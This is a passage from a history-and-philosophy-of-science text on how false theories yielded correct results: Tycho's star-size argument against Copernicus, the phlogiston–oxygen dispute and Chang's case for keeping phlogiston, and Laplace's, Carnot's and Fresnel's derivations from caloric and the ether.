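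Tycho showed that this reply required enormous stars. He could measure a star's position to about an arcminute, so any yearly shift he missed had to be smaller than that, and the Earth's orbit, seen from a star, could be no more than about an arcminute wide. He also measured the apparent width of a bright star as about 2 arcminutes. Since the distance is the same in both directions, the star had to be at least twice as wide as the Earth's orbit. Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, calculates that such stars would be almost 7,000 times as far away as the Sun and hundreds of times as wide. If the Earth were at rest, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and a bright one would be about 80 percent as wide as the Sun.

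Copernicans accepted that the stars were giant. Christoph Rothmann, who corresponded with Tycho, answered that no star was too large for an infinite Creator. Tycho objected that, whatever God could have made, the parts of nature are in proportion to one another. *Of Mites and Men* (2018), which translates Kepler's reply of 1606, notes that Kepler did not dispute that every star was vastly larger than the Sun.

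The telescope did not immediately help astronomers choose between the systems. Galileo argued in 1624 that stars looked much smaller through it than Tycho had thought. But as *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) points out, the telescope also let astronomers detect smaller parallaxes, by a similar factor. They still found none, so if the Earth moved, the stars had to be farther away by about the same factor, which made their calculated sizes about as large as before.

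In 1651, the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli repeated Tycho's calculation with telescopic measurements. He weighed 126 arguments about the Earth's motion, 77 of them against it. According to *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), he thought the argument from star sizes was one of the few decisive ones on either side.

Tycho's reasoning was valid, but it depended on an *auxiliary assumption*, one that a theory needs in addition to its own claims to yield a prediction. He assumed that a star's apparent disc shows its real width, but the disc is an optical effect produced in the eye or the telescope. Jeremiah Horrocks found evidence of this when he watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a star cluster. Each star vanished suddenly, whereas a wide disc would have faded gradually. His observations appeared in print only after Riccioli's book.

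The physics of the time also favoured a motionless Earth. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall towards the centre of the universe, and the Earth rests there because it is made of heavy things. Copernicus had no alternative physics to explain why the Earth moves, or why a stone dropped from a tower on a spinning Earth lands at the foot of the tower. Galileo and Newton later explained that the stone keeps the sideways motion it shared with the tower.

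Riccioli had a better argument, which this reply does not answer. The ground moves eastwards more slowly near the poles than near the equator, so a cannonball fired due north should drift to the east of its target. Gunners had noticed no such drift. The drift is real, but it was too small for them to detect.

### Observations that separated the systems

Venus shines by reflected sunlight, so the shape we see depends on where the Sun is. Ptolemy put Venus's entire epicycle nearer to us than the Sun, so the planet's bright side would always face mostly away from us and we would see only crescents. If the epicycle lay entirely beyond the Sun, we would never see a crescent. In late 1610 Galileo watched Venus change from a small, nearly full disc to a large crescent, so it must pass both behind the Sun and in front of it.

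In effect, this fixed the value of *λ* for Venus and ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement. It was not evidence against Tycho's, in which Venus also circles the Sun, and it gave no evidence about the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn, which Riccioli still placed around the Earth.

The first direct evidence that the Earth moves round the Sun came from James Bradley in the 1720s. He was looking for parallax, but found that stars shifted by up to 20 arcseconds either way, three months out of step with what parallax would produce. He explained the shift by *aberration*. Vertical rain seems to slant towards someone who runs through it, and starlight does the same for an observer on a moving Earth. The Earth's speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which gives an angle of about 20 arcseconds. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel published a convincing measurement of parallax for the star 61 Cygni. It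 was about a third of an arcsecond, which meant the star was more than 600,000 times as far away as the Sun.

The directions in which we see the stars could not by themselves prove that the Earth moves. If a star is at **f** from the Sun, Copernicus's system puts it at **f** − **e** from the Earth. Tycho's system gives the same result if all the stars travel with the Sun on its yearly circle. To reproduce aberration as well, Tycho's system would have to give every star a further yearly motion, with the same angular size whatever the star's distance. But by then few astronomers wanted to keep the Earth motionless. Timberlake notes that the Copernican system had won general acceptance in the eighteenth century, before anyone detected parallax, because it fitted Newton's physics much better than Tycho's did.

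### Was unity evidence of truth?

Kepler and Galileo were Copernicans by 1600, before any of these observations. Crupi (2025), in a chapter of *Proofs and Research Programmes*, asks whether they had good reasons or were lucky. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), thought that the greater harmony of Copernicus's system could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers", since Ptolemy's system could also explain each of the appearances that Copernicus cited. The Jesuit astronomer Christopher Clavius had made a similar point in 1581, when he wrote that an ingenious person can always find false premises from which known truths follow.

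Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar argued in 1975 that even long-known facts can strongly support a theory if the theory yields them without special adjustment. Neil Thomason objected in 1992 that Copernicus had designed his theory to explain retrograde motion, and that Lakatos and Zahar had ignored Tycho.

Crupi replies with a test that doesn't depend on what Copernicus had in mind. A fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory together with another, independent observation, but not from the theory alone. For instance, we sometimes see Jupiter 90 degrees from the Sun. In Copernicus's system, only a planet outside the Earth's orbit can be seen there, and such a planet must appear to move backwards when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. The bare claim that the planets move round the Earth on combinations of circles does not connect these facts. Crupi gives nine cases of this kind.

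Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian account of the virtue of unification*, uses probability to show why such connections count as evidence. The support that two facts together give a theory is the sum of their separate supports plus a term that measures how much the theory makes one fact informative about the other.

Suppose we divide the time between Mars's loops into 12 equal parts, and that opposition and the middle of the loop each have a 1 in 12 chance of falling in any given part. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both fall in a particular part is 1 in 144. On Copernicus's theory they must coincide, so the chance is 1 in 12. The observed match is therefore 12 times as probable on his theory, although the timing of neither event favours it separately. Ptolemy could add a rule that makes them coincide, but before looking at the sky he would have had no reason to expect that rule rather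 than one of the 11 that would keep them a fixed number of parts apart.

Myrvold later argued, in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, that unification supports a theory only when the theory makes facts informative about one another, and that tracing similar phenomena to a common origin is not enough. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid (2025) reply in *Unification and Surprise* that he takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence. Copernicus's theory gains support on either account, because it makes the facts informative about one another.

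It is much less clear that this evidence favoured Copernicus over Tycho. Crupi treats Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's, whose core claims leave the nine facts unconnected. But we could equally take Tycho's core claim to be that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. The match between opposition and retrograde motion is then as probable under Tycho's system as under Copernicus's. So the unity of Copernicus's system was more than a convenience, but it was mainly evidence that the planets circle the Sun.

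Unity was a weaker guide to whether the Earth moves. The Earth's year falls between the periods of Venus and Mars, just as its orbit lies between theirs. In 1619 Kepler published the exact rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. The Earth fits this rule like the other planets. In Tycho's system, the Sun's path round the Earth also fits the rule for the planets' paths round the Sun, but nothing explains why.

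## Phlogiston and whether it was abandoned too early

Tycho and Copernicus agreed about how the planets move relative to one another but disagreed about which body is at rest. Two eighteenth-century theories of burning correspond in a similar way. In both, burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of change, and heating with charcoal can reverse that change in a metal. They differ over whether something leaves the burning body or joins it. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) held that something leaves, and called it *phlogiston*, from a Greek word for "combustible". In the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier argued that part of the air joins the burning body, and named that part oxygen.

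### Two ledgers

Most metals turn into a powder or crust when people heat them in air. Chemists then called this substance a *calx* and now call it an oxide. Rust is a calx of iron. We can write the two theories as:

metal = calx + phlogiston

calx = metal + oxygen

The rest of the two accounts then matches line by line.

| Process | Phlogiston theory | Oxygen theory |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the air | Charcoal takes oxygen from the air |
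| A metal rusts or becomes a calx | The metal loses phlogiston | The metal gains oxygen |
| An animal breathes | The animal gives phlogiston to the air | The animal takes oxygen from the air |
| A smelter heats a calx with charcoal | Charcoal gives phlogiston to the calx | Charcoal takes oxygen from the calx |
| A flame dies in a closed jar | The air can hold no more phlogiston | Too little oxygen remains |
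| Plants make stale air fresh | Plants remove phlogiston from the air | Plants add oxygen to the air |

We can translate the middle column into the right-hand one by replacing "loses phlogiston" with "gains oxygen". In symbols, if *φ* is phlogiston and *O* is oxygen, setting *φ* = −*O* turns the first equation into the second. *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2018) reports that in 1785 the English chemist Henry Cavendish described removing oxygen from a substance as equivalent to adding phlogiston to it.

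Stahl had good evidence for the pattern. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes how an ash forms on melted tin and turns back into tin when someone stirs in oil, resin or fat. Stahl concluded that the fat had supplied phlogiston. Sulphur burns to form an acid, and he could get sulphur back by combining the acid with powdered charcoal. These experiments suggested that something passes between the substances, but did not show what it was or in which direction it moved.

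### Priestley turns a calx back into metal

When some metals dissolve in dilute acid, they release hydrogen, a very light gas that chemists then called inflammable air because it burns. In 1766 Cavendish suggested that this gas was phlogiston escaping from the metal, although it comes from the acid. If he was right, a calx heated in the gas should absorb it and become metal, just as a calx heated with charcoal becomes metal, but Cavendish did not test this.

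In 1783, Joseph Priestley put calx of lead in a glass of inflammable air, inverted over water, and heated it. The calx turned into lead, and the water rose in the glass as the volume of gas fell. Priestley took this as proof that the lead had absorbed phlogiston. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, calls the result the most important problem Lavoisier then faced.

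In fact, the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, which was hard to notice in a glass standing over water. In rounded modern figures, 223 grams of a common lead calx and 2 grams of hydrogen produce 207 grams of lead and 18 grams of water. If the calx had turned into lead by absorbing the hydrogen, the lead would have weighed 225 grams.

Priestley's successful prediction was novel, since Stahl had built the theory without knowing how hydrogen acts on a calx. It followed from two false claims, that metals contain phlogiston and that hydrogen is phlogiston. It came out right anyway because hydrogen, like charcoal, readily takes oxygen from a lead calx, and anything that does this will appear to give the calx phlogiston.

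### Why a calx weighs more than its metal

If metals lose phlogiston when they become calces, they should not get heavier. But 100 grams of lead produces about 108 grams of calx, and chemists knew of such gains before Stahl. He suggested that a calx weighs more because it is denser, although Robert Boyle already knew that calces are less dense than metals. In 1764 the chemist Chardenon proposed that phlogiston was inherently light, so a body weighs less when it contains some. A critic replied that everyone who believed in universal gravitation would oppose him.

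Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed in 1772 that metals in general gain weight in this way. He thought phlogiston made metals lighter because it was lighter than air. Buoyancy is far too weak to explain the gain if metals are weighed in the ordinary way. A 100-gram piece of lead takes up about 9 cubic centimetres, and that much air weighs about a hundredth of a gram.

Lavoisier learned of Guyton's work that year. He burned phosphorus and sulphur in air enclosed over water, and found that they gained weight while the volume of air fell. His best-known demonstration used mercury, which forms a red calx when heated gently in air. The calx turns back into mercury when heated more strongly. In his *Traité élémentaire de chimie* (1789), he describes heating 4 ounces of mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches (about a litre) of enclosed air. At the end, 42 or 43 cubic inches of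 air remained, and this air put out candles and suffocated animals.

Lavoisier collected 45 grains of red calx, about 2.4 grams, and heated it strongly. He obtained 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of gas, in which candles burned brilliantly. When he mixed this gas with the leftover air, he got something like ordinary air again. The volume of gas roughly matched the volume of air that had disappeared, and the mercury weighed 3½ grains less than the calx. By modern atomic weights, 45 grains of this calx contain 3.3 grains of oxygen.

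Priestley had obtained the same gas from the same calx in 1774. He thought things burned well in it because it contained little phlogiston and so could absorb a lot, and he called it *dephlogisticated air*. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out a difficulty with the name. On Priestley's theory, the calx became metal by taking phlogiston from the surrounding air, but he had filled the vessel with mercury, so it contained no air.

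Some later phlogistonists accepted that metals absorb oxygen and held that they also release phlogiston. According to *A Revolution that never happened* (Klein 2014), Priestley and the Berlin chemist Martin Klaproth accepted that oxygen caused the gain in weight. In the ledger, this view is calx = metal − *φ* + *O*. It fits the weights if phlogiston weighs little or nothing, but then phlogiston doesn't help explain them. Phlogiston still helped explain the heat and flame.

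### The dispute over water

In 1781 Cavendish ignited a mixture of inflammable air and dephlogisticated air with a spark and obtained water. Chemists had traditionally regarded water as an element, and Cavendish continued to do so. He proposed that inflammable air was water with extra phlogiston, and that dephlogisticated air was water lacking phlogiston:

(water + *φ*) + (water − *φ*) = water + water

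Lavoisier concluded that water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. This also let him explain Priestley's experiment, since oxygen from the lead calx could have combined with the hydrogen to form water.

In a large public demonstration in 1785, Lavoisier passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings and collected hydrogen at the other end. He believed the iron had absorbed the oxygen, and the weight the barrel gained plus the weight of the hydrogen equalled the weight of the steam used up. He calculated that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. Many phlogistonists rightly doubted this precision, since the modern figures are about 0.888 and 0.112.

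Cavendish's theory could balance the same ledger. He thought that a calx contains water, so if "earth" is what remains of iron without its phlogiston, the gun barrel experiment becomes:

(earth + *φ*) + 2 water = (earth + water) + (water + *φ*)

The left side is iron and steam, and the right side is calx and inflammable air, so the experiment alone could not refute Cavendish. But as Blumenthal and Ladyman note, he had no direct evidence that either gas contained water beforehand, and his account of these gases conflicted with his own theory of acids.

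Priestley stopped identifying inflammable air with phlogiston in 1784 and adopted Cavendish's view of it. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan still equated the two, and held that phlogiston and dephlogisticated air combine to form fixed air (carbon dioxide). Since Cavendish had obtained water from the same ingredients, Kirwan suggested that they form water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. Marie-Anne Lavoisier translated Kirwan's *Essay on Phlogiston* (1787) into French, and her husband and his allies published it with replies to each chapter. Kirwan conceded in 1791, writing that he knew of "no clear and decisive experiment" showing that fixed air formed in this way.

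### What Lavoisier got wrong

Lavoisier thought that oxygen made acids acidic, and its name means "acid-former". His evidence was that sulphur, phosphorus and carbon all form acids when they combine with oxygen and water, and that when an element formed more than one acid, the one with more oxygen was stronger. But his ally Claude-Louis Berthollet found in the 1780s that prussic acid apparently contained no oxygen, and pointed out that water contains a great deal of it without being an acid. We now know that hydrochloric acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine.

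Lavoisier also believed for a time that substances burn only in oxygen. In 1790 the German chemist Johann Westrumb showed that many of them burn in chlorine.

Lavoisier's list of simple substances included caloric, the supposed matter of heat. He held that oxygen gas was a compound of oxygen and caloric, and that burning released the caloric as heat. Klein argues that phlogiston's replacement was caloric more than oxygen, because phlogiston and caloric were both weightless and both explained why fires are hot. She counts 27 hypothetical substances among Lavoisier's 55 simple ones, whereas the phlogistonists had two, phlogiston and the matter of heat. The count is a little unfair to Lavoisier, because most of the 27 were unknown components of familiar acids, and chemists could hope to isolate those components.

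### Chang's case for keeping phlogiston

The philosopher Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. He could not convince himself "that the phlogiston theory was simply wrong". In his view, phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory were both partly successful and, by modern standards, equally wrong. Each side solved the problems it cared about. Lavoisier's side did better with salts, for example, while phlogistonists also tried to explain the weather. Chang finds no neutral way to rank the simplicity that Lavoisier's side valued against the completeness that the phlogistonists valued, and concludes that chemists should have kept both theories.

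Chang also thinks that phlogiston would have been useful later. Stahl held that phlogiston gives metals their metallic character, but in Lavoisier's chemistry metals were separate elements with no common ingredient to explain why they are alike. Modern chemists explain the shine and conductivity of metals by electrons that move freely through them. They also describe a metal as losing electrons when it becomes a calx. For magnesium, this is:

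Mg → Mg²⁺ + 2e⁻

This looks much like metal = calx + phlogiston. The American chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis suggested in 1926 that phlogiston might have sped up the study of electricity, and William Odling had made a similar suggestion about energy in 1871. Chang suggests it might also have helped with the discovery of cathode rays, radioactivity and the photoelectric effect.

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang suggests that when philosophers can't explain why scientists changed their minds, the usual description of what happened may be wrong. By his account, many chemists resisted Lavoisier long after 1789, including committed phlogistonists such as Priestley and James Watt, undecided chemists such as Cavendish, and new opponents such as Humphry Davy. He attributes Lavoisier's eventual success largely to *compositionism*, the growing tendency to think of substances as made of elements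 that chemists can weigh.

### The replies

Kusch responds to Chang's list with figures for France, where 45 authors had accepted the main points of Lavoisier's chemistry by 1789, another 24 accepted them in the 1790s, and only six continued to resist. Three of the people on that list had died by 1786, and Berthollet, whom Chang counts as undecided, published attacks on phlogiston.

Kusch also denies that there was a single phlogiston theory to keep. Chang usually treats phlogiston as a weightless fluid, which suits the comparison with electrons, but Kirwan identified it with hydrogen, which has weight. Chemists who connected phlogiston with electricity disagreed about what either was. The leading expert on the connection, the Dutch scientist Martinus van Marum, adopted Lavoisier's theory in 1785 because he found it more useful for his electrical research.

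Kusch then argues that even if the experiments alone didn't settle the matter, most chemists had good reason to trust Lavoisier's side. His example is a dispute in Germany over whether the red calx of mercury gives off oxygen when heated. In 1790 and 1791 several phlogistonists reported that fresh calx did not. When others repeatedly obtained the gas, the phlogistonists said that it came from water in the calx, which a careful chemist would have driven off first. In 1793 the Berlin chemist Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, using some calx that his opponents had sent him. The gas weighed as much as the calx had lost, and within months the leading phlogistonists gave way.

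This is a good reason for a chemist in 1793 to have believed Lavoisier. It doesn't quite answer Chang, who asks whether some chemists should have kept working with phlogiston. A scientific community can benefit when a few members pursue a theory that most of the community reasonably thinks is false.

Klein disputes that there were two rival traditions. Both sides treated phlogiston and oxygen as ordinary ingredients that combine and separate in the laboratory, and phlogistonists had pioneered quantitative analysis. She calls Lavoisier's classification a "mirror image" of theirs, because they regarded metals and sulphur as compounds, and calces and sulphuric acid as simpler substances, while he held the reverse. Chemists could change sides easily, and she thinks many did so partly because his system was consistent and easier to teach. If she is right, less was lost when chemists abandoned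 phlogiston, since they could restate much of the theory in Lavoisier's terms.

Blumenthal and Ladyman give the most direct reply on the evidence, comparing the theories available in 1790 and 1791 topic by topic. They insist on comparing whole theories, so anyone who credits Cavendish's account of water must also count his account of acids, which contradicts it. Priestley proposed a series of compositions for dephlogisticated air, and the phlogistonists generally rejected one another's theories. Lavoisier's claims about composition were consistent and chemists could test them by weighing, even though some proved false. Blumenthal and Ladyman conclude that the comparison overwhelmingly favoured Lavoisier by 1790 but had been less clear before 1785. This agrees with Berthollet's explanation of his own change of mind. He wrote in 1785 that he had defended phlogiston as long as Lavoisier could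 not explain where inflammable air came from.

Chang answered Kusch and Klein in *The Chemical Revolution Revisited* (2015). He accepted Klein's point that Lavoisier did not drastically change what chemists thought substances were, but maintained that the two sides differed in their methods. He still held that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete, and denied that chemists had overwhelming reasons to trust him. He also wanted to leave room for individuals and smaller groups of chemists to decide for themselves.

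Chang is probably right that continued work on phlogiston would have done little harm, but his claim about its benefits is weaker. Davy, a leading electrochemist with powerful batteries, had the chance to develop the connection between phlogiston and electricity. He considered reviving phlogiston after 1807 but soon dropped the idea, and Kusch suggests that his interest came partly from wartime rivalry with France. The resemblance between phlogiston and electrons was much harder to see before anyone knew that electrons existed.

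### Did "phlogiston" refer to anything?

The usual view is that the word "phlogiston" didn't refer to anything, because nothing fits enough of what chemists believed about it. Hydrogen burns and can turn a calx into metal, but pure metals don't contain it. Metals do contain electrons, but when magnesium burns, these pass to the oxygen and remain in the calx, whereas phlogiston was supposed to escape. Defining phlogiston as "minus oxygen" matches what is gained and lost in the reactions, but an absence of oxygen isn't a substance.

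The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that whether a term refers to something real can vary from one use to another. Priestley was referring to oxygen when he described breathing dephlogisticated air, because that was the gas he had inhaled. But when he explained dephlogisticated air as air without phlogiston, no real substance fitted the description.

In *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* (2011), James Ladyman allows that some of the theory's central terms can be regarded as referring, but he doesn't think realists should rest their case on this. He argues that the theory correctly described part of the world's causal structure. Burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of reaction, now called *oxidation*, and it has an inverse, now called *reduction*. On this structural realist reading, a theory can be right about relations even when it is wrong about the things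 related. The reading explains Priestley's success with hydrogen and is compatible with Ladyman's later view that chemists were right to give up phlogiston.

It is harder to say how a chemist in 1780 could have known which parts of the theory to trust. He might have trusted only the changes he could run in both directions, such as tin to ash and back. That would have preserved the pattern of reactions that the theory described, but it would not clearly have ruled out phlogiston itself, which Kirwan, a few years later, believed he could collect in a jar.

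## Correct results from caloric and the ether

Lavoisier's chemistry replaced phlogiston but kept caloric, a supposed fluid of heat whose particles repelled one another. A body became hotter when it gained *free* caloric, but it could absorb *latent* caloric without getting hotter, as melting ice does. Nothing could create or destroy the fluid, so the total amount of heat never changed. Physicists who thought light was a wave believed in the ether because they assumed light needs something to travel through, as sound needs air.

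Caloric and the ether do not exist, but physicists who believed in them derived formulas that are still in textbooks. For each formula, we can look for the step that uses the false assumption and ask whether a weaker, true assumption would have been enough.

### The speed of sound

A sound wave is a moving pattern of squeezed and stretched air, and it travels faster if the air is stiffer. Newton calculated its speed as √(*P*/*ρ*), where *P* is the pressure of the air and *ρ* is its density. He assumed that squeezing air into 1 percent less space raises its pressure by 1 percent. At 0°C and normal pressure, *P* is 101,325 pascals and *ρ* is 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre. The formula then gives a speed of 280 metres per second, but the true speed is 331 metres per second.

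*Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) describes how physicists tried to close the gap between the calculated and measured speeds of sound. Newton calculated 979 feet per second, but experimenters who timed the delay between a gun's flash and its bang measured 1,142. Newton proposed that solid particles take up a tenth of the distance through air and that sound crosses them instantly, which raised his figure to 1,088. He attributed the rest of the gap to water vapour. Later physicists rejected this explanation but had no better one for most of a century.

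By 1802 Pierre-Simon Laplace had found the real cause. Newton's assumption about pressure holds only if the temperature stays the same, but air warms up when compressed. A sound wave compresses the air too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster.

In 1816 Laplace used caloric to work out how much faster. Suppose that some air in a rigid vessel needs 1 unit of heat to warm by 1 degree. If the air can expand as it warms, it needs 1.4 units. Laplace thought that the extra 0.4 units became latent. The ratio of the two amounts, 1.4, is now called *γ*. With modern figures, his argument for air at 0°C, which is 273 degrees above absolute zero, goes like this:

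1. Warm the air by 1 degree and let it expand. It takes in 1.4 units of heat and expands by 1/273 of its volume.
2. Quickly squeeze it back to its original volume. The latent 0.4 units become free and warm it by another 0.4 degrees.
3. The air now has its original volume but is 1.4 degrees warmer than at the start, so its pressure is higher by 1.4/273.

The compression therefore raises the pressure by 1.4/273, whereas Newton would have expected 1/273. The air is *γ* (1.4) times as stiff as in his calculation, so the speed of sound is √(*γP*/*ρ*), or 331 metres per second.

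The false assumption, made in step 2, is that the air still held the 0.4 units as latent heat. That heat had in fact become work when the air pushed back the atmosphere in step 1. Squeezing the air in step 2 does the same amount of work on it, and this work becomes heat again. For the very slight squeezing in a sound wave, both explanations give the same answer.

### Laplace's numbers

Laplace also needed a measured value for *γ*, and the caloric theory led him to a wrong one. In 1813 François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard published measurements of how much heat a fixed volume of air gives off as it cools. When they raised the pressure by 36 percent, the heat rose by 24 percent. Laplace assumed that these amounts showed how much caloric the air contained, and he divided 36 by 24 to get *γ* = 1.5. This gave a speed of sound of 345 metres per second, compared with the measured value of 337 that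 he used.

The agreement was an accident. The same volume holds 36 percent more air at the higher pressure, so the heat should also have risen by 36 percent. With correct data, Laplace would have divided 36 by 36 and arrived at Newton's formula.

In 1821 Laplace proposed a different theory of caloric. It predicted too high a speed of sound, so he supposed that some heat escaped from the wave after all. In 1822 he decided that this heat became latent instead. Finn notes that the same faulty measurement fitted each version.

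Laplace's final calculation of the speed of sound, in 1823, was essentially independent of any theory of heat. It used a value of *γ* that Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter had measured, apparently by a method that Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes devised. The experimenter pumps a little air out of a vessel, opens a valve just long enough for air to rush in, and closes it. The incoming air compresses and warms the air already inside. As the air cools, the pressure falls again. If the pressure starts 14 millimetres below that of the atmosphere and ends 4 millimetres below it, then *γ* is 14/(14 − 4), or 1.4. Gay-Lussac and Welter got 1.3748, which gave a speed of 337 metres per second. The latest measurement was 341.

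So Laplace could get the right answer from a measured ratio and two true premises, that compressing air warms it and that the heat has no time to escape. But he kept caloric. He used the new ratio to calculate what Delaroche and Bérard should have found at their higher pressure, and got an increase of 25 percent. He considered this good support for his theory, though the true increase is 36 percent. The Victorian historian of science Whewell observed that Laplace's theory of gases rested entirely on heat being material.

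A close match with one number was weak evidence. John Herapath, who rightly thought that heat was motion, put an extra √2 under the square root in Newton's formula for the speed of sound without good reason. This factor of 1.414 brought his result closer to the measured speed than Laplace's.

### Carnot's engines

The French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and whether another vapour would do better than steam. He gave his answer in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824). *How analogy helped create the new science of thermodynamics* (Norton, 2022) sets out his argument in detail.

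A steam engine takes heat from a hot boiler and releases heat into a cold condenser. Carnot believed that caloric was indestructible and that the engine therefore used none up. He thought the engine did work by letting caloric fall from a high temperature to a low one, as a mill wheel does work by letting water fall. A given amount of water falling a given distance can do only so much work, whatever the design of the wheel, and Carnot argued that engines have a similar limit.

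He imagined a *reversible* engine, which can run backwards and use the work it would have done to carry the same caloric back up to the boiler. In such an engine, heat passes only between bodies at almost the same temperature, because a larger drop in temperature would be a fall that did no work. Carnot then argued that no engine can do better than a reversible one:

1. Suppose a reversible engine lets 100 units of caloric fall from the boiler to the condenser and does 10 units of work.
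2. Suppose a better engine does 12 units of work with the same caloric and the same two temperatures.
3. Use 10 of those 12 units to run the reversible engine backwards. It lifts all 100 units of caloric back into the boiler.
4. Everything is as it was at the start, except that 2 units of work have come from nothing.

Carnot regarded this as impossible, so no better engine can exist. If both engines are reversible, neither can produce more work than the other from the same heat. The most work a unit of heat can produce therefore depends only on the two temperatures, and steam is as good as any other vapour.

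### What Clausius kept and changed

This conclusion is correct, but the argument contains a false premise. An engine turns some of its heat into work, as James Joule's experiments of the 1840s indicated. If we measure heat and work in the same units, an engine that takes 100 units of heat from the boiler and does 10 units of work releases 90 into the condenser, and the better engine would release 88.

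We can repeat step 3. The reversible engine, running backwards, takes 90 units of heat from the condenser, adds 10 units of work, and returns 100 units of heat to the boiler. The boiler has lost no heat overall. The condenser has lost 2 units of heat, and 2 units of work are left over. That work came from the condenser's heat and not from nothing, so Carnot's contradiction has disappeared.

In 1850 Rudolf Clausius repaired the argument with a new premise, that heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. If the better engine does 10 units of work, it takes 83⅓ units of heat from the boiler and releases 73⅓ into the condenser. The reversible engine uses that work to take 90 units from the condenser and put 100 into the boiler. Overall, 16⅔ units have moved from cold to hot and nothing else has changed, which contradicts the new premise.

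William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used a different premise, that no engine can keep doing work just by cooling a single body. Both premises are versions of the *second law of thermodynamics*.

Clausius therefore kept Carnot's reversible engine, his method of coupling two engines, his conclusion, and his idea that an engine needs somewhere cold to release heat. Norton calls Carnot's mistake fortunate because it led him to this last idea. Someone who knew that heat can become work might have expected the best engine to convert all its heat to work.

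Later physicists also supplied the formula that Carnot lacked. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat it takes in into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the boiler and condenser, measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, this is 21 percent. Carnot had wondered whether a given amount of caloric does more work in falling from 100 to 50 degrees or from 50 to 0. For the same amount of heat taken in, the lower fall can produce more work, converting up to 15.5 percent of the heat, compared with 13.4 percent for the upper fall.

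Carnot's argument would also have worked with Thomson's premise, which is true and weaker than Carnot's own assumptions. The two coupled engines leave the boiler unchanged, so they do work by exchanging heat with the condenser alone, which Thomson's premise forbids. Carnot's assumptions imply that premise. If caloric is indestructible, an engine connected to only one body must have returned all the caloric it took by the end of each cycle, so any work it did would come from nothing.

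But in 1824 Carnot had no other good reason to believe Thomson's premise. Norton points out that Carnot did not need a second law because he believed in caloric and ruled out perpetual motion. Once physicists accepted that heat can become work, they had to add the second law as a separate assumption.

Carnot's comparison with falling water also holds for a reversible engine if caloric is replaced by *entropy*, a quantity that Clausius introduced later. When a body takes in heat reversibly, its entropy increases by the heat divided by the body's temperature above absolute zero. Suppose a reversible engine takes 373 units of heat from a boiler at 373 degrees above absolute zero and releases 293 units into a condenser at 293 degrees. It takes in 1 unit of entropy and releases 1 unit at the lower temperature, as Carnot thought it did with caloric. Its work is 80 units, which equals the 1 unit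 of entropy multiplied by the 80-degree drop in temperature.

Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, suggests that philosophers make too much of physicists dropping the words "caloric" and "ether", since a theory can continue after its terms are abandoned. But caloric was not simply entropy under another name. Friction creates entropy, whereas caloric theory held that nothing could create caloric. Also, the experimenters who thought they were measuring caloric were measuring heat.

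### Fresnel's equations for reflected light

When light strikes glass, some reflects and the rest enters the glass at a different angle. In 1823 Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much reflects. Let *i* be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and *r* the same angle for the ray inside the glass. A wave's amplitude is the size of its vibration. Let *R* be the amplitude of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave.

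Fresnel had concluded that light vibrates across its direction of travel, as a shaken rope does. The vibration can be parallel to the surface of the glass, or it can lie in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays. His results for the two cases were:

*R* = −sin(*i* − *r*)/sin(*i* + *r*) for vibrations parallel to the surface

*R* = −tan(*i* − *r*)/tan(*i* + *r*) for vibrations in the plane of the rays

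For light that strikes ordinary glass head-on, both formulas give an amplitude of one fifth, so the glass reflects one twenty-fifth of the energy, or 4 percent. The tangent formula gives zero when *i* and *r* add up to 90 degrees, which for glass happens when *i* is about 56 degrees. At that angle, all the reflected light vibrates parallel to the surface, as David Brewster had already found by experiment.

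Fresnel made three assumptions about the ether:

- It is equally stiff everywhere but denser inside glass, and this is why light travels more slowly there. If light is *n* times slower in glass, the ether there must be *n*² times denser.
- It does not slip along the surface, so its sideways movement is the same just outside the glass as just inside.
- The reflected and transmitted waves together carry as much energy as the incoming one.

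If *T* is the amplitude of the wave in the glass divided by that of the incoming wave, then for vibrations parallel to the surface these assumptions give:

1 + *R* = *T*

(1 − *R*²) cot *i* = *T*² cot *r*

The first line is the no-slip condition. The second is the energy balance, and its cotangents come from the densities, speeds and angles. Dividing the second line by the first gives (1 − *R*) cot *i* = (1 + *R*) cot *r*, and solving for *R* gives the sine formula.

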